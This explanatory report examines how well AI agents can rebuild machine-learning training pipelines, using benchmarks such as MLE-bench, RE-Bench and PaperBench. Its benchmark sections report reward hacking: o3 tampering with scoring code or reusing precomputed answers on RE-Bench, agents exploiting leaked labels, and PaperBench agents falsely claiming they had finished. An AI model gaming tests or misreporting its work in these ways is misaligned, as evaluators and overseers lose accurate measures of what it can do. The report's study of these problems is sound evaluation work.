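# How well current AI systems can rebuild machine-learning training pipelines

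## What a training pipeline contains and what rebuilding one requires

A training pipeline is the software used to train a machine-learning model on data. For large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, it includes programs that clean and package text, code that defines the model, code that spreads training over many computer chips, and tools that save, test and further train the model.

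Training has two main stages. In pre-training, traditionally the larger stage, a model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, write working code or operate other software.

The ability of AI systems to rebuild a pipeline would matter if, for example, a law or agreement stopped training for some years and the expert teams dispersed. The models they had already trained would still exist. If those models could restore the lost software and skill, training would restart much sooner than if people had to recover them on their own.

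### From web pages to a batch

The parts of a training pipeline are easiest to see by following one batch of text through a real run. The AI company Reflection describes one in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. Its pre-training took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning.

Data preparation comes first. Reflection's team started from 245 billion raw web pages, extracted the text with an in-house parser that keeps mathematics and code intact, and deleted exact duplicates, which left 97 billion documents. The next step, filtering, involves harder choices. The team calculated that the field's standard quality filters would have removed 80 to 88% of the technical web text it ended up using. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar trade-off at Meta, where engineers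 deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a bucket of 30 million documents. This removed some good text along with the navigation menus, but they kept the rule because models trained on the result did better, which they could only learn by experiment and not from a specification.

Next, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, and a token covers about four characters of English. The pipeline then packs the tokens into sequences of equal length. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, gives the example of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, whose roughly 100,000 words become about 125,000 tokens, enough for 123 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

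Beam's sequences are 16,384 tokens long, and one sequence can hold several documents. The data loader, the program that feeds sequences to the chips, therefore has to mark where each document ends so that the model does not treat one document as context for another. A batch is the set of sequences that the model processes before each update to its parameters. Reflection's figures for the opening phase of the run imply a batch of about 50 million tokens.

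### One training step

The model code then processes the batch in a step called the forward pass. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the small GPT-2 model that Avesani and colleagues use), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that combine information from earlier tokens. Finally, it assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of being the next token.

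The loss measures how bad the model's predictions were. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Many tests report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as someone guessing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

In the backward pass, the software works back from the loss through the layers and computes a gradient for each parameter, which measures how much and in which direction the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. A whole batch rarely fits in memory, so the chips process it in portions and add up the gradients. Avesani and colleagues could fit 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens on a single 48 GB card, so a batch of 524,288 tokens required 16 forward and backward passes before each update.

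The optimizer step updates the model's parameters once per batch. Most large runs use Adam or a close variant, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each parameter's update. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens at 50 million tokens a batch, which works out to roughly 473,000 steps.

### Why one chip is not enough

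Those running averages are expensive. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out where the memory goes when a run uses Adam with mixed precision, meaning that it does most arithmetic on 16-bit numbers and keeps a more exact 32-bit copy for the updates. Each parameter needs:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit working copy
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit master copy
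- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages, at 4 bytes each

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.12 terabytes of memory. The H100 chips on which Meta trained Llama 3 have 80 GB each, so the model would completely fill fourteen of them before training began.

Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass produces and the backward pass uses later. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that a GPT-2 model with only 1.5 billion parameters needs about 60 GB for activations when trained on 32 sequences of roughly a thousand tokens at a time, compared with 24 GB for everything in the list above. Engineers can discard most activations and recompute them when needed, which reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation.

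The figure of 16 bytes per parameter is a convention that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses, but some training setups use less memory. *M+Adam* (2026) lists a version of Adam with 16-bit averages at 10 bytes per parameter, counting the master copy, the averages and the gradient. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would need 700 GB, which would still take nine chips. Beam's engineers kept both the master copy and the optimizer's numbers in 32 bits.

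Time is the other obstacle. Avesani and colleagues' card processed about 105,000 tokens a second with a GPT-2 of about 128 million parameters. If speed falls in proportion to size, a model ten times larger would need more than three years on that card to process a trillion tokens.

### Three ways to split the work

Engineers therefore distribute training, and they have three basic ways of doing it.

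Data parallelism gives every chip a copy of the model and a different share of the batch. After the backward pass, the chips combine their gradients, usually through an operation called AllReduce, which adds up the gradients and returns the total to every chip. Each copy then makes the same update. This saves time but doesn't reduce the memory each chip needs. Rajbhandari and colleagues reduced it by having each chip store only a share of the optimizer's numbers, the gradients and, in the fullest version, the parameters, and fetch the rest when needed. With 64 chips, the fullest version cuts the memory each chip needs for these items 64-fold and raises the traffic between chips by about half.

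Pipeline parallelism (unrelated to the term "training pipeline") splits the model's layers across chips. With 96 layers and eight chips, the first chip runs layers 1 to 12 and passes its activations to the second, and so on. Gradients pass in the opposite direction. Chips are idle until they receive data from other chips, so engineers split each batch into smaller pieces that different chips can process at the same time.

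Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer so that several chips each do part of one large matrix multiplication. The chips typically must combine results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice more in the backward pass, so the method works well only over very fast links.

Large runs combine all three. For the main phase of training Llama 3's largest model, Meta used 16,384 GPUs, arranged as 8 (tensor) × 16 (pipeline) × 128 (data). Each group of 128 GPUs ran one full copy of the 405-billion-parameter model on 16 sequences at a time, making a batch of about 16 million tokens across all 128 groups. Meta split tensors across eight GPUs because each of its servers holds eight, with fast links between them. Beam also needs its experts split across GPUs. These are alternative sub-networks, 256 in each main layer, and each token uses eight of them.

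Apart from rounding, the layout should make no difference to what the model learns, but in practice it can. Meta's engineers found several numerical faults by comparing the training loss under different layouts. This matters when judging AI-written training code, because a program can run to the end without an error message and still compute the wrong thing.

### Checkpoints and evaluation

Hardware failures are routine in long runs, so the run periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy from which it can restart. Restarting takes more than the parameters, so Beam's checkpoints also hold the optimizer's numbers and the run's position in the data. Without that position, a restarted run would repeat or skip some text.

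Evaluation means measuring the model on material kept out of its training. Much of it happens before the main training run. Reflection's team tested each proposed change to the recipe on a series of smaller models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and treated differences in compute efficiency of less than 5% as noise. So a pipeline also includes a way to run many small experiments and compare them fairly.

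### The post-training loop

Pre-training leaves a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, Meta's team in 2024 relied on example answers and on human judgements about which of two answers was better. Current pipelines add a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The company RadixArk describes the software for this in *Miles v0.1* (2026). The loop runs as follows:

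1. Generation engines, running the current model, produce a group of attempts at each task. For a coding task, the model works in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can run commands and edit files.
2. A test suite or another check scores each attempt.
3. The trainer compares attempts at the same task with one another and updates the parameters to favour the better ones. If every attempt got the same score, there is nothing to learn from the group, and the system can discard it.
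4. The trainer sends the new parameters to the generation engines.

If these steps ran one after the other, most of the chips would sit idle until the slowest attempt finished. Miles can therefore run generation and training at the same time. Some attempts then come from an out-of-date model, and Miles drops those that are too old. The generating software and the training software may also hold different versions of what the model produced, which is a worse problem. RadixArk's engineers warn that such a mismatch corrupts the gradient "without producing any error".

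Reinforcement learning can now take more computation than pre-training. Beam's main reinforcement-learning run used about 10,500 GPUs for around four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts, with four to five GPUs generating attempts for each GPU training the model. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the time gives about twice the chip time of Beam's pre-training. Rebuilding only the pre-training described in *Beam Model Technical Report* would therefore leave out most of the computation.

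### What the engineers do

Few developers write all of this from scratch. Reflection based its training framework on Megatron-LM, a public code base that is also used to test whether AI systems can modify production software. Instella-MoE, another 2026 model, was built almost entirely with public frameworks. Its developers used Megatron-LM for pre-training and Miles for reinforcement learning, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). The difficulty of rebuilding a pipeline therefore depends on what survives. Public code probably would, but private changes, tuned settings and the experience of people who have kept troubled runs going are more at risk.

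The engineers' job divides into six parts, and skill at one is weak evidence of skill at another.

The most basic task is writing training code, which consists of a loop, a loss and a data loader that train or tune a model on one machine. A related task is reproducing a method from its description, which is harder than it sounds because descriptions leave out details. Avesani and colleagues complain that technical reports often omit how the developers split the model and where they placed the chips.

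Another part of the work is making existing code faster, often by rewriting kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU. Reflection's engineers found a kernel that took up so much of the GPU that communication stalled. Replacing it made each training step 10% shorter.

Building a system almost from scratch requires more design, because the engineer has to choose the architecture as well as implement it. Changing a large framework instead requires fitting the change into code that many other people wrote and depend on. *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) notes that vLLM, a widely used framework for running models, accepted 1,918 changes in June 2026 alone. The last part is running and debugging at scale, where the code may be finished but problems arise from thousands of machines working together for weeks.

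### Three questions to put to any test

These tests usually evaluate an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a terminal and a code editor. The program that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the harness, and the best-known harnesses are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A score reflects both the model and the harness, so *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counts each pairing it tested as a separate agent, for a total of 11 from seven models and two harnesses.

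How to interpret a result depends mostly on what the agent started with, the scale at which its code ran, and what counted as success.

In the pre-training task that Zhou and colleagues set, the agent starts with nanoGPT, a small public training program, and eight million documents already converted to tokens. It has twelve hours and no internet access. The task therefore involves almost no data cleaning, but the model's design and most of the training speed are up to the agent. Deng and colleagues instead give their agents a production framework as it stood just before its developers made a real change, along with a description of what the change must do. The agents have two and a half hours to write the change.

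Zhou and colleagues' task uses four GB300 chips for a total of 48 chip-hours, while Beam's pre-training took about 3.2 million. The task also doesn't require tensor or pipeline parallelism, because the human-built model in the comparison has about a billion parameters, which at 16 bytes each take up about 16 GB and fit on one chip. Deng and colleagues use machines with eight GPUs, and 20 of their 36 tasks need more than one GPU. Those tasks can expose errors in how a model is split across chips, but they can't show how the code behaves on ten thousand chips.

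Researchers usually judge success by comparing the agent's result with a baseline, the existing human-built solution. Zhou and colleagues train their baseline with Megatron-LM and a published recipe, on the same chips for the same twelve hours, and compare perplexity on 4,007 private documents. They regard matching the baseline as evidence that an agent could replace the human-built solution at that layer. That seems fair for a run of that size, but they chose the better of two published configurations, and a human team tuning specifically for a twelve-hour run might well have beaten it.

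Deng and colleagues count a task as resolved when the agent's code passes at least as many tests as the developers' own code, and the resolved rate is the share of tasks resolved. They check whether the code computes the right values, which is numerical correctness, and whether it also does what the change was for, which is behavioural correctness. For example, a patch meant to save memory can pass every numerical test without saving any.

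Any measure of success is also open to reward hacking, which is raising the score without doing the intended work. For example, a language model whose code lets it see the next token will have a very low perplexity but be useless for writing. Zhou and colleagues therefore also have each submitted model complete 500 private passages, and a model that gets none of them right fails regardless of its perplexity.

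## Training and tuning models on one machine

Writing code that trains a model on one machine is the most basic part of the engineers' job. Two tests from late 2024, MLE-bench and RE-Bench, measure how well agents do this and compare them with people. Scores on MLE-bench have since risen from about 17% to between 70 and 80%, although some of the gain comes from extra hardware and faults in the test. RE-Bench offers a closer comparison with human experts, but its best-known result is for models from 2024.

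### How MLE-bench works

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. An organiser publishes a dataset and a measure of success, and teams spend weeks or months building a model that makes good predictions on data whose answers they can't see. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past competitions into a test for AI agents. The OpenAI team chose them by hand from 586 candidates, looking for problems that resemble current engineering work. Entrants predict how quickly mRNA vaccines break down in one competition and find ink in scans of ancient scrolls in another.

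For each competition, the agent gets the description, the data and 24 hours on a machine with a single A10, a GPU with 24 GB of memory. It must write the code, train a model and submit a file of predictions. The agent can use a tool to check the file's format, but not its score. It may not look up solutions online or fill in predictions from its own knowledge, because the aim is to measure engineering rather than recall.

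Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues split the public training data again, usually holding back 10% of it as a new test set, so the answers to many of the test questions have been on the internet for years.

The team also sorted the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to write a sensible solution, excluding model training time. They judged that 22 would take under two hours, 38 two to ten hours, and 15 more than ten. Many researchers run only the 22 easiest, a subset called MLE-bench Lite, because a single run of the full set can take 1,800 GPU-hours.

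### What a medal requires

The main score is the share of attempts that win a medal of any colour. Kaggle gives medals by rank, and the cut-offs depend on how many teams entered. MLE-bench applies the same rules to the final human leaderboard, as if the agent had entered at the time:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
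| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 places |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 places | Top 50 places | Top 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams |

A medal is therefore much easier to win in a small field. A competition to detect insults in online comments had 50 teams, so twentieth place (the top 40%) earns a bronze. A competition to tell icebergs from ships in satellite images had 3,330 teams, and a bronze there requires a finish in the top 10%. The gap is proportionally wider for gold. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) puts the gold cut-off at fifth place in the insults competition (the top 10%) and sixteenth in the iceberg competition (the top 0.5%).

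The human scores also date from when each competition was held. The insult competition ran in 2012, when the gold cut-off was an AUC of 0.833. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen insult above a randomly chosen harmless comment, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ScienceFlow, a 2026 agent, averages 0.959. That would have won easily in 2012, but the agent could start from language models that did not exist then. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, though the much longer time human teams had partly offsets it.

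Medals can also hide real differences between agents. In one competition, to spot cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams have a perfect score. *MLE-World* (2026) notes that a submission with an AUC of 0.99996 therefore wins no medal, even though it beats almost 88% of the field. The paper also compared two versions of an agent on 17 competitions, with three attempts at each. One won gold in 11.8% of attempts and the other in 5.9%, a difference of three gold medals. Yet the version with fewer golds submitted valid solutions more often (96.1% against 78.4%) and ranked about ten percentage points higher on average. A gap of a few percentage points in medal rate is thus weak evidence that one agent is the better engineer.

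### From 16.9% to around 80%

In 2024, the best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview running in AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. AIDE is a harness built for Kaggle competitions that repeatedly prompts the model to improve its solution until time runs out. Failures were often basic. Agents crashed their own runs by overloading the machine's memory or disk, and they rarely considered how long their code would take. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a second GPU, they found no sign in the logs they read that the model had tried to use it.

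Scores on the benchmark's public leaderboard then climbed quickly, reaching 77.8% on 3 February 2026 with an agent called Disarray, which combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Later results come from the developers' own papers. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports medals in 70.2% of attempts over three full runs. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.0% for its own system and 73.3% for a comparison run of Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

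| Date | Agent | Model | Medal rate | Budget per competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 16.9% | 24 hours, one A10 |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 35.1% | 12 hours |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 56.4% | 24 hours |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% | 12 hours |
| February 2026 | Disarray | Four models | 77.8%, with known leakage | 24 hours |
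| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2% | 24 hours, up to two GPUs |
| August 2026 | Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 24 to 36 hours, up to eight H100 jobs at once |
| August 2026 | Praxist | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.0% | 24 to 36 hours, up to eight H100 jobs at once |

These figures are not directly comparable because the budgets differ. The original setup allows 24 hours on one A10, while eight 24-hour jobs on H100s, which are far more powerful, use up to 192 GPU-hours. Hardware now affects the score too. The ScienceFlow team estimates, from records of which competitions used a second GPU, that its agent would have won medals in about 63.6% of attempts with only one GPU.

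Even so, the improvement is far too large for hardware alone to explain. MLEvolve scored 61.3% in half the standard time, and ScienceFlow's estimated single-GPU score is almost four times the 2024 record.

### Leaked answers and the top scores

The leaderboard marks Disarray's entry for "known leakage". A leak is information in the files given to the agent that reveals the test answers. According to a footnote, some competitions are partly exploitable, and for entries after April 2025 the mark means the developers have said their agent uses leaked labels.

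The maintainers list four competitions with leaks of this kind. In one, the task is to predict whether a request for a free pizza on an internet forum will succeed, and a field in the data names the person who gave the pizza. An agent that notices this field can predict the outcome perfectly. ScienceFlow's average AUC was only 0.771, which suggests that it didn't use the leak, though the score still earned a medal. The gold cut-off is 0.979, so some human teams may have found the leak.

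Four competitions are worth at most 5.3 percentage points, so even if Disarray owed all four of those medals to leaks, its score without them would still be about 72%. However, other leaks could exist that nobody has listed. The mark also depends on developers reporting their own agent's behaviour, so an unmarked entry isn't necessarily clean. Disarray's 77.8% is therefore not a reliable measure of engineering skill alone. The ScienceFlow team leaves Disarray out when it presents 70.2% as the best result so far.

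Praxist's 80.0% has a different problem, in how the reported attempts were chosen. Li and colleagues audited their results more carefully than most developers report doing. They threw out 90,423 attempts that descended from contaminated ones, which lowered the medal on four competitions. But for each competition, they report the highest-scoring officially graded attempt that passed the audit, while an agent in the standard setup must choose its submission without knowing its official score. If the official scores decided which attempt counted, as that description suggests, Praxist had an advantage that could be large. In 2024, o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% to 34.1% when Chan and colleagues counted the best of eight attempts.

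The Claude Code result may be more informative, since neither the harness nor the model was built for Kaggle. Five competitions count as failures because the benchmark's screen for severe cheating left them without a score. Claude Code won medals in 55 of the other 70. Its model fees for the 75 competitions were $38,370, compared with $3,054 for Praxist. Both figures come from a single run, so they don't show how much the scores would vary.

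### Memory or skill

A model could also do well because it remembers the competitions, since winning solutions are public and models train on much of the public internet. To test for this, Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o's underlying model was with each competition's web pages, using the probability it gave to their text. They found no link between familiarity and performance. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise, and the medal rate went from 8.5% to 8.4%.

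Those checks are reassuring about GPT-4o, but the team warned that they don't guarantee anything about later models. One result from 2026 is suspicious. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, the gold cut-off among 1,688 teams was a log loss of 0.984, where lower is better and an entry with no predictive value scores 1.096. Claude Code scored 0.872, about twice the improvement over 1.096 that was needed for gold. Newer language models may be better judges of chatbot answers, or a model that the agent downloaded or ran may have been trained on the same public data that the test questions came from.

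Performance also drops on less familiar problems. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2026) built a similar test from 20 medical-imaging competitions, which involve large three-dimensional scans, specialised data preparation and long training runs. They tried three harnesses, including AIDE and ML-Master, with versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile, beating practically none of the human experts. Current agents might do better, since these models are older than those behind the best MLE-bench scores. But in September 2025, GPT-5 with R&D-Agent won medals in 35% of MLE-bench competitions, and that skill evidently did not carry over well to medical imaging.

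### How much the harness contributes

MLE-bench scores depend partly on the harness. In 2024, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. OpenHands and MLAB, which are general-purpose harnesses, tended to stop early, sometimes within the first few minutes, although they were instructed to use the whole day.

With newer models, scores still depend on the software built around the model. *MLExpert* (2026) reports that a small model, Nex-N2.5-mini, won medals in 47.0% of MLE-bench Lite competitions with a harness designed for this work and 36.4% with Claude Code. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes a system that saves what it learns as reusable skills. The system scored 77.3% on Lite after a long campaign of accumulating skills, compared with 40.9% in a single pass from a cold start.

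One of ScienceFlow's runs on the iceberg competition shows what a good harness adds. The agent first trained neural networks on the images. When further work on them stopped helping, it went back to a saved copy of its earlier workspace and trained a model based on decision trees, using features the networks had extracted. When a later attempt to combine models failed, the agent again returned to a saved state and tried another approach. Over the run, the loss on the agent's own validation data fell from 0.110 to 0.060.

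ScienceFlow also used a separate controller to manage the hardware. The controller stopped a job that was leaving the GPU idle, and when a heavy job could not run, it switched to a lighter one that produced a valid submission in 14 seconds. Problems like these ended many runs in 2024. On MLE-bench Lite, ScienceFlow won medals in 80.3% of attempts when it had both the controller and the ability to return to saved states. The rate was 66.7% without the ability to return to saved states and 69.7% without the controller.

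ScienceFlow achieved this with a cheap model. In every Lite competition, its model fees averaged less than $2 up to the first medal, or over the whole run if it won none. If engineers had to rebuild a pipeline with surviving AI models, they would therefore also want the surviving harnesses, or would have to write new ones.

### RE-Bench and its human experts

MLE-bench compares agents with people who worked under different conditions, often years earlier. RE-Bench was designed to make the comparison fairer. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 61 experts who made 71 attempts of eight hours each at the same tasks as the agents. The tasks are also closer to the work of an AI company. There are seven environments:

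- Shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the script does.
- Write a faster GPU kernel for a prefix sum, an operation that computes running totals.
- Predict the best model size and number of training steps for a run of 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, using only experiments at least fifty times smaller.
- Build a model that predicts text using only a small set of permitted operations.
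- Repair a language model whose embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens, are in the wrong order.
- Use reinforcement learning to turn GPT-2 into a model that answers questions well.
- Write a harness that gets an older model, GPT-3.5, to solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust.

The script-shortening task resembles one that Anthropic gives its own models, which is to speed up the training code of a small language model.

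Each environment has its own raw score, so METR converts them to a common scale. The starting solution that everyone receives is worth 0, and a strong reference solution is worth 1:

normalised score = (raw score − starting score) ÷ (reference score − starting score)

For the kernel task, for example, METR lists a starting time of 4.76 milliseconds and a reference time of 1.6 milliseconds. The raw score is the natural logarithm of the time, which is 1.56 for the start and 0.47 for the reference. If an agent writes a kernel that takes 2 milliseconds, its raw score is ln 2, or 0.69, and its normalised score is (0.69 − 1.56) ÷ (0.47 − 1.56), or about 0.80.

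Because the score uses a logarithm, each halving of the running time adds about 0.64 points, however fast the kernel already is. The score can also exceed 1, and a kernel that took 1 millisecond would score 1.43.

### Who does better with more time

In METR's 2024 results, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when given two hours per environment. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours in total.

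The agents' early lead is unsurprising, because they read and write code much faster than people, and an expert may need much of the first two hours just to understand the problem. People gained more from additional time, which is the more interesting result.

The 32 hours are the total for several separate attempts, of which only the best counts. For the experts, this corresponds to four eight-hour attempts. The result therefore shows that the best of four expert attempts was much better than the best that an agent could produce in the same total time. It is weaker evidence of what one person or agent could do in one 32-hour attempt.

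The RE-Bench result also describes agents from 2024, so it is too old to show whether experts would still be ahead. According to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, RE-Bench is now one of three sets of tasks METR uses to calculate time horizons, which estimate how long a task a model can complete. Time horizons can't settle the question either, because they combine RE-Bench with much shorter tasks and don't compare people and agents at each time budget.

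MLE-bench provides some indirect evidence that agents have become better at using time. In 2024, raising GPT-4o's limit from 24 to 100 hours increased its medal rate only from 8.7% to 11.8%. ScienceFlow had won medals in 35 competitions after four hours and in 54 after 24 hours, counting the best result from its three runs. Part of that difference arises because ScienceFlow's gain is measured from hour four rather than hour 24, and many medals require models that take hours to train. No human experts worked under the same limits. It is reasonable to expect that the 2024 gap between agents and human experts at 32 hours has narrowed or reversed, but confirming this would require new attempts by both groups.

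### Reward hacking on RE-Bench

Models sometimes get high scores on RE-Bench by cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this behaviour, known as reward hacking, in recent models, especially OpenAI's o3, which tampered with the scoring code or looked for an answer that the scorer had already computed. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. Across the benchmark, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common as on HCAST, METR's larger collection of software tasks, where it occurred in 0.7% of runs.

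METR suggests the difference may arise because the agent can see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. Its tasks are also harder, which could make an honest solution less attractive. Ignorance of the user's intentions is not a good explanation for the cheating, since o3 answered no all ten times METR asked whether one such plan matched those intentions. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. The human experts had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one comparable case of cheating among them.

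A single dishonest submission can greatly raise an average score. In the kernel example, a submission that faked a measured time of a thousandth of a millisecond would get a normalised score of about 7.8. One such run among ten would raise the average by nearly 0.8, as much as if all ten had gone from the starting solution to a kernel that takes 2 milliseconds.

For this reason, METR looks for runs in which the model cheated successfully and excludes them from its capability results. It found them by checking unusually high scores by hand and by having another model read the run records. Each method missed cases that the other caught, so METR warns that its counts may be well below the true number. The excluded runs also don't show whether the model could have solved the problem honestly.

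### Using a training library and building one

Both tests give the agent a clearly stated problem and a metric to improve. Chan and colleagues point out that real AI research often has neither, and that choosing the data and metric is part of the job. MLE-bench also supplies clean, well-documented datasets. The data work described in *Beam Model Technical Report* was much less tidy, and engineers had to decide which of billions of web pages to keep.

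The software around the model is mostly ready-made, too. An agent in MLE-bench can call a library such as PyTorch to compute gradients and update parameters, and it can download a pretrained model. A medal is therefore evidence of skill in choosing and combining existing tools. This isn't a flaw in the test, since most engineers would approach a Kaggle competition the same way. RE-Bench requires somewhat deeper engineering work, since the agent has to write a kernel in one environment and speed up a training script in another, but each environment is a self-contained problem that an expert can make progress on in a day.

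Neither test requires the agent to maintain software. A medal-winning program has to work only once, on one machine, for one dataset. Maintainers of a training library have to keep it working for other users, on new chips and with new models. A fault in code that divides a model among thousands of GPUs also may not appear when the model runs on one.

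## Rebuilding an experiment from its published paper

Engineers who had lost a training pipeline might still have papers and technical reports that describe it. Rebuilding working software from a description is a different skill from improving a score on a well-defined problem, and researchers test it by asking agents to replicate published machine-learning experiments. Headline scores from 2025 and 2026 on the best-known of these tests, PaperBench, are not directly comparable. The 2025 score of 21% comes from the full test, in which the code has to run and produce the paper's results, while the 2026 score of 93% comes from a version in which a language model only reads the code.

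### How PaperBench works

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Their subjects include reinforcement learning, image models and the fine-tuning of language models. The OpenAI team behind the test estimates that replicating any one of them would take a human expert at least several days. For each paper, the test runs as follows:

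1. The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which the authors clear up ambiguities. It may use the internet, but not the authors' code or anyone else's replication.
2. The agent writes a code base from scratch, including one script that runs all the experiments. In the original tests it had up to 12 hours and a single A10, the same GPU as in MLE-bench.
3. The graders copy the code to a fresh machine and run the script there. This makes it easier to tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.
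4. A language model, called the judge, grades the submission against a rubric that the agent has not seen.

The rubrics took the most work. Each one required several weeks and the help of one of the paper's authors, because the team broke the paper down into requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these items, which are of three kinds:

- **Code written** (3,674 items): the source code appears to contain a correct implementation of some part of the paper.
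- **Code executed** (4,076 items): that part actually ran when the graders ran the script.
- **Results matched** (566 items): the output agrees with what the paper found.

One paper, for example, is about predicting which examples a language model will forget when it learns something new. A code item requires the agent to have written code that generates and grades the model's answers on a particular dataset. An execution item requires the script to have run the prediction method without one of its components, on every model and dataset in the paper, and recorded the scores. A results item requires those scores to show that the method gets worse without the component.

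Every item is pass or fail. The items form a tree, in which each branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it, and the score at the root is the final one. Suppose a small rubric gives code a weight of 2 and gives execution and results a weight of 1 each. A submission with all the right code, half of which ran, and no matching results would score:

(2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4 = 0.625

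The submission scores 62.5% without reproducing any results. Starace and colleagues designed the scoring this way so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. If the rubric had covered only results, nearly every agent in 2025 would have scored close to zero. However, this design means that a score of 60% doesn't show that an agent replicated 60% of the findings.

The number of items of each kind doesn't measure how much that kind affects the overall score. One paper, on neural networks that solve physics equations, accounts for 1,815 of the execution items but has the same influence on the score as any other paper.

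### Agents and PhDs in 2025

In the main 2025 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 13.2%. The other four models scored 6% or less. Most models often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. Their scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes, although the graders allowed 12 hours.

These results came from a simple harness called BasicAgent. A second harness, IterativeAgent, removed the option to stop early and prompted the model to work in small steps. This raised o1 to 24.4% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 16.1%, so the ranking of the two models depended on the harness. Scores also varied widely between runs. With IterativeAgent, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts at the same paper.

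The breakdown by kind of item is more informative than the totals:

| Attempt | Code written | Code executed | Results matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent, 20 papers | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 20 papers | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent with 36 hours, 20 papers | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best human attempts, 3 papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Almost all of the agents' credit came from code that looked right. They wrote a lot of it but failed to put the pieces together, test them and run them. Tripling o1's time did not change how much code it got right and only slightly improved its other two scores.

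The human figures come from a small study. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning, and collected three attempts to rebuild the experiments in each of four papers. Participants worked part-time for up to four weeks and could use AI assistants. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. One of these ended after 24 hours of work, leaving three papers for the comparison at 48 hours. On those papers, the human attempts averaged 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

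As on RE-Bench, the agent led in the early hours. o1 gained little after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The size of the gap is much less certain, because it is based on three human attempts, each selected as the best of three, while o1 had no such selection. Even these human attempts matched fewer than one in ten of the papers' results by weight, so a low score in the last column does not show incompetence.

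### What the 2026 scores measure

Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version of the test, PaperBench Code-Dev, that drops the execution and results items. The judge checks whether the source code implements each part of the paper, without running it. The agent doesn't need a GPU, and grading costs about $10 a paper instead of $66.

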